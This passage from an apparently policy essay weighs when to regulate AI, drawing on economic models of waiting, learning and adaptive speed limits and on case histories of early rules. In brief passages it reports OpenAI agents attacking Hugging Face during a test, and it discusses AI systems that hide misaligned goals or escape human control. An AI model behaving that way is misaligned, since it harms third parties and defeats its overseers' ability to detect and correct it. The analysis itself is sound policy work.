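"Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in December. At the rate of improvement MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, the best models at the end of a three-year freeze would have about 27,000 times the effective computing power of the best models at the start. Congress could amend its law sooner, but it might fail to. Fiefia's objection applies even more strongly to the July text of the FRONTIER Act, in which the preemption never expires.

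Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Radical Optionality*, considered the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged it worse than nothing as written, because it preempted so many state laws. His view is consistent with his general argument for keeping the ability to regulate, since preemption would prevent state legislatures from acting on new evidence.

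### When different laws teach something

Cihon and colleagues describe a school of thought in international governance that resembles the idea of states as laboratories. It favours "polycentric" arrangements, with many centres of authority, partly because people can try different policies and copy what works. Cihon and colleagues are unsure that AI governance would improve on its own in this way, since great powers can dominate the choice of forum and a few companies hold most of the computing power.

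For varied laws to work as experiments, the rules have to be comparable. If one state requires chatbots to warn teenagers about self-harm and a similar state does not, researchers can compare what happens in each. If the second state also bans the chatbots from schools and changes its privacy law, they can't tell which rule made the difference. Outcomes also have to be observable, and frequent enough for a difference to show before legislators must decide. The harm has to stay mostly within the state that chose the rule, because otherwise a careful state suffers from its neighbour's mistakes and its own rule appears to have no benefit.

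AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes, children's use of chatbots and automated hiring meet these conditions fairly well, because they affect many people and victims can often complain to a local authority. Unfair hiring is harder to observe, because rejected applicants rarely know why a program ranked someone else higher. To study it, a state would first have to make employers keep records. Companies can also spoil an experiment by applying the strictest state's rule nationwide, since people in every state then get the same product and researchers have no comparison group.

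Catastrophic risks from frontier models meet almost none of the conditions. A company trains a model in one place and offers it everywhere, so a strict law in Utah does not protect people there from a model that someone built carelessly elsewhere. The worst outcomes are also too rare to compare. Suppose that lax rules carry a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe and strict rules a 1% chance. In a ten-year trial of both, the chance that no catastrophe would occur under either is

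$$0.98^{10} \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.74.$$

The strict rules would halve the danger, but researchers would most likely see no difference. Otherwise, they would learn from a disaster, which might spread beyond the places that took the risk. Fiefia himself would leave it to the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Reporting duties for frontier developers are an exception. One state might require incident reports within 15 days and another within 3, or one might protect every employee who raises a concern and another only safety staff. Officials could see within a year or two which rule produced earlier and more useful information. The information would help other states too, so it would not matter that the danger crosses borders. But the FRONTIER Act's original section 9(b) would end much of this variation, because it covers disclosure, audits and incident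 reports. Floor preemption would still let states try rules stricter than the federal minimum.

The choice of a path for advanced AI is poorly suited to state experiments. If California alone halted frontier training, companies could move the work to Texas, and people in California would still face most of the danger. A halt or slowdown needs one authority that covers all the main developers in the country, while competition under light rules has less need of a common decision. The White House is right that states are too small for this, but in its framework it asks Congress to override state laws without creating a new federal regulator for AI. If Congress did that and set no limits of its own, it would in effect be deciding for the whole country to leave frontier development to the companies.

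## Whether waiting teaches more than it costs

Leaving frontier development to the companies for now could still be sensible if Congress will know much more in a few years and will still be able to act on what it learns. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, starting with whether to develop wilderness, and some now apply the same reasoning to AI.

### The value of keeping a choice open

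Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody knows how much people will later value the wilderness. Owners who preserve the land can still build on it later, but once they build, they cannot bring the wilderness back. Arrow and Fisher showed that preserving the land is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests. They called the difference quasi-option value. It comes from being able to use what people learn later, so it exists even for someone who does not mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

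Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the idea standard in the theory of business investment with their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), the lesson of this literature is that a firm should generally want more than a positive expected profit before it makes an investment it cannot undo. Suppose a factory costs 100 and will be worth either 160 or 60, with equal probability. Building it now yields an average profit of 10. A firm that waits until it knows the value will build only in the good case, so its average profit is 30, minus whatever it loses through the delay. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the two possible values were 200 and 20, building now would still yield 10 on average, but waiting would yield 50, minus any loss from the delay.

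Rinehart applied this reasoning to regulators and concluded that they should often wait. But option value favours whichever act people can reverse. It is a reason to delay a law if the legislature cannot repeal it, and also a reason to hold back an AI system if the company cannot withdraw it once it is in use. Rinehart quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who wrote that an investor never really chooses between adopting and not adopting, only between adopting now and deferring the decision. That is equally true of a company with a new model to release. A government that delays a law to keep its options open may therefore lose other options while companies go on releasing models.

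Tewari mentions a warning, from earlier work on business strategy, that not every decision made in stages is a real option. Someone holds an option only if they have a credible right to act later, can limit their losses until then, and will face a decision. A legislature too gridlocked to act on new evidence fails the first condition, so waiting has no option value for it.

### When waiting is the better bet

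An example with invented figures, taken from none of these economists, shows what a government would have to believe before waiting made sense. It has six quantities:

- A danger from AI is real with probability $p = 0.1$.
- If it is real and nobody prevents it, it does harm of $D = 60$.
- A rule adopted now prevents the harm, but costs $c = 4$ if there was no danger, for instance in useful products that companies never build.
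- If there was no danger, the government repeals the rule and saves a share $s$ of that cost.
- If the government waits and the danger is real, it finds out with probability $k$. It never gets a false alarm.
- Once it has found out, it manages to adopt a rule in time with probability $r$.

An early rule has an expected cost of $(1-p)c(1-s)$, because it costs something only if there was no danger. Waiting has an expected cost of $pD(1-rk)$, because the harm occurs only if the danger is real and the government either misses it or responds too late. Waiting is therefore better when

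$$rk > 1-\frac{(1-p)\,c\,(1-s)}{pD}.$$

If nobody could learn anything, the government would compare an expected cost of 3.6 for the rule (with no savings from repeal) with 6 for doing nothing, and it would adopt the rule. If it were sure both to find out and to act in time, waiting would cost nothing and would save the whole 3.6. Between these extremes, waiting is better only if the chance of acting in time is above a certain threshold:

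| Share of cost saved by repeal ($s$) | Chance that waiting reveals a real danger ($k$) | Waiting is better if the chance of acting in time ($r$) exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.875 |

Easy repeal makes waiting less attractive because it reduces the harm from an early mistake. The expiry dates that Dickinson and Frazier recommend would therefore weaken the argument for delay, if they work. Winter and Bullock's programme strengthens it, because better tests raise $k$ and trained officials raise $r$, which both make waiting safer.

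The result also depends heavily on the size and probability of the danger. If $D$ were 600 instead of 60, with no savings from repeal, $rk$ would have to exceed 0.94, so the government would have to be almost certain of learning and acting in time. But if $D$ were 60 and the probability of the danger were below 6.25%, an early rule would not be worth adopting even if nobody learned anything by waiting. Two people who agree about how quickly governments learn could therefore still disagree about waiting, if one fears extinction and the other fears a bad year for hospitals.

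Narayanan and Kapoor consider such probabilities meaningless for AI, so they would not accept these calculations as a way to decide. The example still helps separate the parts of the disagreement, because $s$ and $r$ are facts about legislatures, for which there is a historical record, while $k$ depends on the danger itself.

### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman calculate how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, many sectors each use an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. People may later discover that the new technology has many harmful uses, which the economists call a disaster. Some sectors can then switch back, but others are stuck with the new technology, and the damage they do grows as it improves.

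People learn about the risk by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, so each year without one makes it a little less likely that one is coming. If that probability starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

In their main numerical example, a sector should switch when

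$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is what the sector gains now, its output with the new technology, $Q_N$, minus its output with the old one, $Q_O$. The right side is what it risks, where $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the probability that the sector would be unable to switch back. The brackets contain everything a stuck sector would lose from then on, where $\delta$ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output, $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

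Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, the old technology's growth at 2% a year and the chance of being stuck at one half. At the initial 20% risk, a sector whose damage would equal its output should switch once the new technology is 25% more productive than the old one. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, a sector whose damage would be three times its output should wait until the new technology is more than four times as productive. If it grows by 3.8%, that sector should not switch until the risk has fallen below 4%, which takes about 36 years. All sectors have adopted the slower-growing technology after about 40 years, and the faster-growing one after almost 60.

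Acemoglu and Lensman admit it is surprising that a better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that the damage grows along with the technology. The other is that when the future benefits are very large, a short delay hardly reduces them. But the effect is this strong partly because of the figures they chose. In their formula, a permanent loss that grows by 3.8% a year counts as 500 times the first year's loss, because the discount rate is only slightly higher than the growth rate. With a discount rate of 5%, the multiple would be only 83. The finding also applies only to sectors where the possible damage exceeds the benefit. In other sectors, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. They stress that nobody knows the right values and that readers should interpret their conclusions with caution.

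In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax tailored to each sector would fix both problems, but a government would need to know a lot about the potential damage in each one. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that the EU AI Act, which puts stricter rules on high-risk uses, follows similar reasoning.

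This supports caution about using AI more than it supports slowing its development. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, whereas a halt or slowdown would change that rate. People also learn just as quickly if nobody uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by saying that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses before a technology is widespread, but they concede that early use might speed up learning and so justify experiments in a few sectors.

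### Learning from use

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that the only way to deal properly with AI's long-term risks is to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If he is right, a government that delays the use of AI also delays the evidence it is waiting for.

Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto developed this objection in reply to an earlier version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes that people can discover a harm only by using AI, and that more use makes discovery more likely. In his two-period model, a planner can withdraw AI in the second period if harm appears in the first, provided that withdrawal is possible.

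Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does harm of 4 in each period if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt it only if the probability of harm, $\mu$, were below 25%. But if everyone uses AI in the first period, the planner finds out for certain whether it is harmful and stops if it is. Adoption is then worthwhile as long as

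$$(1-4\mu)+0.9\,(1-\mu)>0,$$

which is true for any probability below about 39%. (Gans's manuscript prints the general threshold with a minus sign where his own expression for the payoff implies a plus.) Even a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period may therefore want people to use it, because of what they would find out.

Gans then compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers discover harms without AI being widely used. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this kind of learning. The table shows how each kind changes the best rate of early adoption, compared with no learning. An optimist here is a planner who already expects AI to do more good than harm.

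| How people learn | If people can abandon AI later | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

Gans's argument works well for some AI systems and badly for others. Misleading answers or new kinds of fraud show up when many people use a chatbot, and a company can switch the chatbot off if it runs on the company's own computers. But once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Some dangers also arise before anyone outside the company uses the model, as they did when OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face during a test.

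Gans thinks laboratory testing teaches more when a product behaves in the lab much as it does in the world, as drugs and building materials mostly do, and less when people change their behaviour in response to it. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have broader effects once millions use it. Gans also warns that learning is of little use without an alternative to switch to. Military needs shaped early nuclear power, and the industry became tied to designs that other priorities, such as safety, might not have favoured. He therefore wants public money for AI designs that the market neglects.

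### Test first, then approve

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles look for a compromise between releasing an AI system to everyone and withholding it entirely. In their model, a developer can release the system to a limited group of users, see what happens, and then release it widely or withdraw it. The chance of learning something rises quickly with the first users and more slowly after that. For example, if the developer needs 10,000 users to be sure of learning, 100 users might give it a 10% chance and 2,500 a 50% chance.

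A government tax on the harm would work if developers and the public agreed about the risks, but Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic. Suppose a product would earn its developer 50 but might do harm of 1,000, which the developer would have to pay for. The public thinks the probability of harm is 10%, so it expects a loss of 100. A developer who thinks the probability is 1% expects to pay only 10 and releases the product. The government could charge optimistic developers more, but then every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

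Under their two-stage solution, the regulator permits full release if the risk looks low enough. Otherwise it limits the number of users, looks at the results, and then either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't have to find out what the developer really believes. It also doesn't have to promise anything in advance, because it makes the second decision only after seeing the results. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that in their model this does as well as a perfectly informed planner who shared the public's beliefs. More than 50 financial regulators already run such schemes, usually called regulatory sandboxes. The three economists see a similar approach in Anthropic's decision of April 2026 to restrict the initial release of its Claude Mythos model.

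The scheme depends on being able to withdraw a system. If that is impossible, Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator permit any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid the rest, with no testing stage. They also assume that harm is proportional to the number of users, so a small test carries a small risk. That assumption is reasonable for political polarisation or bad advice, but not for a model that might help one user make a biological weapon or might escape the company's control.

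Tewari, an investor who studied the same choice from a company's side, adds that a pilot is worth running only if its lessons are worth more than it costs. He also finds that faster progress can lead a company to delay full deployment and run a pilot in the meantime, because whatever it installs today will soon be out of date. His model leaves out competitors and any harm to the public, so it does not show that society should wait. But a legislature can also take a step between waiting and acting fully, by requiring reports and outside tests, as Casper and colleagues recommend, and learning from them before it decides on stricter rules.

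### A speed limit that follows the evidence

People learn about AI both by using it and by waiting, and until recently economists modelled the two separately. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also of MIT, combines them. They describe a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, for instance by training a larger model or serving more users. The company can scale up further later but can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Both scaling up and waiting may reveal the answer, but scaling up irreversibly increases the harm if the technology is bad, while waiting postpones the benefits if it is good.

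The two kinds of learning can also interact. A side effect might become visible only after a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed, so a brief, large trial and a long, small one could both miss it.

The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it may gain more than its share if the technology is good or bear less than its share of the harm if the technology is bad. It also knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how much more risk it will accept, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result.

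One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may go in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose, given what it knows, if it ran the company itself. Below the cap, the company pays nothing and does as it likes. For example, a regulator might let companies train models up to a certain size this year and raise the limit next year only if tests find nothing alarming.

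Their first theorem is that no other policy has a better guaranteed result than the cap. The main idea of the proof is that, in the worst case, the company knows no more than the regulator, so the regulator could do no better than make the decisions itself, and the cap achieves the same result. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Because it is more willing than society to take risks, it stays below only if it has learned, or expects to learn, something that makes doing so better for society too. The regulator therefore benefits from what the company knows without having to find out what it is.

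In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the best policy included a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experiments. When the analysis accounts for time, the best policy keeps only the limit, which now changes over time.

### Why a later government would keep the limit

The second theorem is that the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that is also time-consistent, provided that the technology has a finite number of possible levels. A regulator who set it would still want to keep it at every later point, even if the company had done something unexpected. Koh and Sanguanmoo list three ways in which a policy can fail this test:

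1. The company may stop or continue in order to influence what the regulator does next, because it knows the regulator has made no binding promise.
2. The regulator may rule out some possibilities as it learns, and a policy that guarded against them then looks needlessly costly.
3. Once the technology has reached a higher level, the regulator may simply have less reason to carry out what it had planned.

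Other policies can offer the same guarantee only if they have the same cap and, on balance, do not charge the company for reaching it. Some of these policies would reward the company for moving closer to the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator would later do better by removing the reward, because without it a company that had learned something worrying would stop sooner. A regulator would have no such reason to change the simple cap.

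Governments find it very hard to bind their successors, and Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that a company has little reason to follow a rule it expects the next government to abandon. If later officials will want to keep the rule for their own reasons, the company has less to gain by waiting for them to give in.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's time-consistency result applies only to a regulator whose goals stay the same as it learns more. It doesn't rule out a policy change after an election, because a new president may have different goals. One who cared more about beating China, or less about remote risks, would choose a higher cap on the same evidence.

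The companies in their model also choose only how far to scale up. They cannot do safety work, which a binding promise secured in the earlier licensing example. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to a technology that may become safer over time, as researchers find remedies and governments build institutions, and find that the speed limit is still the best policy. But a binding promise might still be needed to make the companies pay for safety research.

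They model the cap as an infinite penalty for exceeding it, so nobody in the model ever does. They leave where to set it, who should decide and how to enforce it to democratic debate. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments now looked premature. Their reasons were that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that scaling them up had taught people a great deal.

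### Rivals, captured regulators and silent dangers

These models have one government and, in most of them, no foreign competitor. A rival changes the calculation because a national rule cannot stop a danger that arises abroad. Suppose that in the invented example a rule, early or late, prevents only a share $v$ of the expected harm. Waiting is then better when

$$rk>1-\frac{(1-p)\,c\,(1-s)}{v\,pD}.$$

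If repeal saves nothing and $v = 0.75$, the threshold for $rk$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and if $v$ is below 0.6, the early rule is not worth adopting at all. This is a reason to delay purely national rules, but also to start early on an agreement with China, which would raise $v$ but could take years to negotiate. A rival can also make waiting less valuable, because a government that fears falling behind may refuse to slow down no matter what it learns, which lowers $r$.

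Economists have begun to study such races separately. Guerreiro and colleagues mention work by Lian and Schaab on how competition between countries affects their incentives to regulate, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. None of the learning models described here includes a foreign government that might speed up when another slows down.

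The regulators in these models also want what is best for society, but Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that in practice dominant companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, considers this a neglected part of the subject and describes how companies and countries use regulation to protect their interests. A captured regulator might set a speed limit too high to constrain the leading companies, or write conditions for approval that only they can meet. A regulator might also know too little. Koh and Sanguanmoo's company can affect what the regulator learns by choosing how far to scale up, but it cannot hide accidents or report only favourable tests, as real companies can unless the law makes them report. A single public cap would at least be easier for outsiders to check than a complicated schedule of taxes.

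Waiting is least useful against a danger that gives no warning. Acemoglu and Lensman treat years without bad news as good news, which is correct only if a real danger would probably have become visible by then. In the invented example, the danger starts with a probability of 10%. If waiting reveals a real danger four times out of five, a period without bad news lowers the probability to about 2%. If waiting reveals it only one time in ten, the same period lowers the probability to just over 9%, and the early rule is the better choice even if the government is certain to act in time.

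Kokotajlo fears that an AI system with the wrong goals would hide them, which would mean that $k$ is low. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that tests on weaker systems reveal little about the first system able to escape human control, scaling up will not give a reliable warning either. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people also survive the disaster and can undo part of it, which would not be true of extinction.

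An adaptive speed limit can still apply to such a danger, but the regulator has no evidence for adjusting the cap if neither time nor scale reveals anything before it is too late. It has to set the cap by its initial estimate of how likely the danger is, and Yudkowsky, Amodei and Narayanan disagree about that likelihood.

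## Whether early rules lock in errors

Regulators who have to guess how dangerous a technology is will sometimes guess wrong. Dickinson and Frazier, like Bengio and colleagues, fear that such mistakes become permanent. If they are right, we would expect past early rules to have stayed in force even after evidence emerged against them.

An early rule can also fail without locking anything in, if a government abandons or postpones it before anyone knows whether it was wrong. Making rules easier to amend helps prevent lasting errors, but it also makes good rules easier to drop. The record of AI regulation is short, so two older cases from biology are useful for comparison.

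### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The draft regulated AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. This approach suited software sold to sort job applications, but not a general-purpose model, which can sort applications, write essays and produce code without its developer intending any of these in particular. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) calls the draft's focus on usage scenarios outdated for this reason.

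EU member governments were already discussing a text on general-purpose AI systems in May 2022, under the French presidency, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Yet people usually say that the EU added general-purpose models to the AI Act after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) holds that the chatbot caught European policymakers off guard. The European Parliament was slower than the governments, and its draft report had no amendments on the subject, as Open Future's *IMCO-LIBE draft report* noted. ChatGPT made the issue urgent, and by December 2023 negotiators had agreed on a separate set of duties for general-purpose models.

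The drafters corrected their largest error in under three years, before the Act became law. This was fairly easy because a draft binds nobody. They also tried to make the new part adjustable. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the Commission can also designate a model by decision. The Commission may also change the threshold without new legislation.

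The Act's definition of a "serious incident" is a part of the original design that survived by oversight. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. These are events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use and never adapted it for models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026). OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and damaged no physical object, so on a literal reading the company had no duty to report it. OpenAI did report it, and the Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. The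 EU did not change this definition when it amended the Act's definitions in July 2026.

### What the Omnibus postponed and what it corrected

The July amendments came in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It delayed the duties for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

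The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. It says that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much, but its recitals give no figure. Nobody had yet applied the duties, so nobody knew whether they worked. The EU had failed to prepare for its own law, and it postponed the duties without changing them.

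Other parts of the Omnibus did correct mistakes. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The EU decided that this rule didn't suit many companies, especially small ones, and after about 18 months replaced it with a duty to support staff in learning. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", under which harmless features, such as those for convenience, could have counted as high-risk. The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Act already required the Commission to keep the list of bans under review, and a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok had given legislators a reason to extend it.

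The European Parliament passed the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it as one of ten such packages the Commission had proposed since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals. The Omnibus therefore reflects a general wish to cut regulation as well as experience with AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force.

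The delay may lock in products that the rules were supposed to govern. Companies can keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if they put the first unit on the market before the duties begin and do not significantly change its design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024 to prevent discrimination by programs that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law required companies to run risk programmes, assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). It was to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026), and replaced it before then.

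By then xAI had sued, and Colorado's attorney general had said he would not enforce the act that summer. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court had blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April while the case continued, but that no court had decided whether the act was valid.

Sponsors introduced the replacement on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it on 7 May by 34 votes to 1, and the House passed it on 9 May by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of care. Companies must instead tell people when a program materially influences an important decision, explain its role within 30 days if the decision goes against them, and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human review.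 These duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News, in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". The first act never took effect, so it produced no evidence about how much discrimination it would have prevented or what it would have cost. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes both the change and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws to concerns about overregulation. The known effects are that companies spent money preparing for a law that never applied and that neither version protected anyone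 for more than two and a half years.

### The US executive order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The Commerce Department could update this provisional threshold.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of others from the Biden years. It had lasted less than 15 months. On the same day, DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled some of the best American models. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek had trained it with a twenty-fifth of the computation at which the order required reporting. The threshold was therefore a poor measure of capability by then, but Trump revoked the order because he opposed its whole approach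 to AI, and a better threshold would not have prevented this.

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations has outlasted the order itself. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use it to define a frontier model. The Institute for Law & AI expects developers to build models below this threshold that are more capable than today's best. It adds that public data do not show whether OpenAI's internal model, which was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, was above the threshold. The institute wants California to require reports on all of a frontier developer's models, whatever their size, and to let a state agency add new kinds of reportable incident without a new statute. Legislators seem to have copied the figure from one text to the next because it was familiar. If so, this is a small case of lock-in, even though the original rule was easy to repeal.

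### China's early rules

On 25 November 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates text, images, sound or video. Companies had to label synthetic content and tell users about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, argues that the rules were soon obsolete because regulators had not anticipated the mass use of chatbots, and that few non-specialists adopted the term "deep synthesis".

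The regulator's new rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after it had issued the first set. It could act so quickly because it didn't need a vote in a legislature. It also revised the rules after criticism of an early draft, which would have required companies to ensure that their models' output was true and accurate. The final version required them only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

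Neuillé somewhat overstates the failure. The deep synthesis rules stayed in force alongside the new ones. The regulator had misjudged the scope of the problem, but its main remedy, labelling synthetic content, was still useful and is if anything more important now that so many people can make such content. It is hard to say how much the misjudgement harmed Chinese companies, because they had little time to build anything around the first rules before the new ones arrived.

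### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into living cells. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and they largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound the researchers it funded and prohibited some experiments.

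The scientists had overestimated the danger. The laboratory strain of gut bacteria they used turned out to survive poorly in people. NIH researchers also tested whether such bacteria could infect mice when given the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found them far less infectious than the virus. The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, two and a half years after issuing them. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

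The error slowed some laboratories and made their work harder. In 1978, for example, a Harvard team working on the human insulin gene travelled to a British military research centre to use a maximum-containment laboratory. But American companies soon built a large industry on the technology. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments in July 1976. It was meant to last three months, but the city ended it after seven, once a panel of residents had heard the evidence and recommended going ahead with safeguards.

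### Europe and genetically modified crops

Europe took much longer to change its policy on genetically modified (GM) crops, which later came from the same science. In October 1998 the EU stopped approving new GM crops, and the following year several governments said they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU passed those rules and approved a GM maize for import in 2004. But for most of the time since, farmers have been able to grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation, and more than half did.

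In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 GM legislation also covers plants made by newer gene-editing methods, including the best known, CRISPR, which scientists developed about a decade after the law was written. The Commission proposed looser rules for many gene-edited plants in 2023, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, 27 years after approvals stopped.

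In 2010 the Commission published a summary of more than 130 EU-funded research projects, which found that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. By then the industry had lost some of its confidence in European governments, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. Estimates of the harvests and income that farmers lost vary widely. Many supporters of the restrictions don't consider them a mistake, because they care more about herbicides or the power of seed companies than about food safety. But as a response to health risks, the restrictions stayed in place for many years after the evidence stopped supporting them, which makes them the clearest example of lock-in here.

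### Why some rules changed and others stuck

| Rule | Who could change it | Time until the main change | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Parliament and member governments, on a Commission proposal | 2 years after the Act took force | Late standards and authorities, pressure to cut regulation |
| Colorado's AI Act | State legislature and governor | 2 years | Lawsuits, industry and federal pressure |
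| US executive order | President | Under 15 months | Change of president |
| China's deep synthesis rules | Regulator | Under 9 months | New technology |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | NIH | 2½ years | Experiments and expert advice |
| EU restrictions on GM crops | Parliament and member governments, on a Commission proposal | About 27 years, to the provisional deal on gene editing | New methods, scientific and economic arguments |

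Rules changed fastest when a single official or agency could change them, which supports letting regulators rather than legislators set technical details. But procedure explains only part of the difference in speed. In both EU cases, Parliament and the member governments had to agree, yet the EU postponed the high-risk AI duties after two years and took more than a decade longer than that just to propose a way out of its GM rules.

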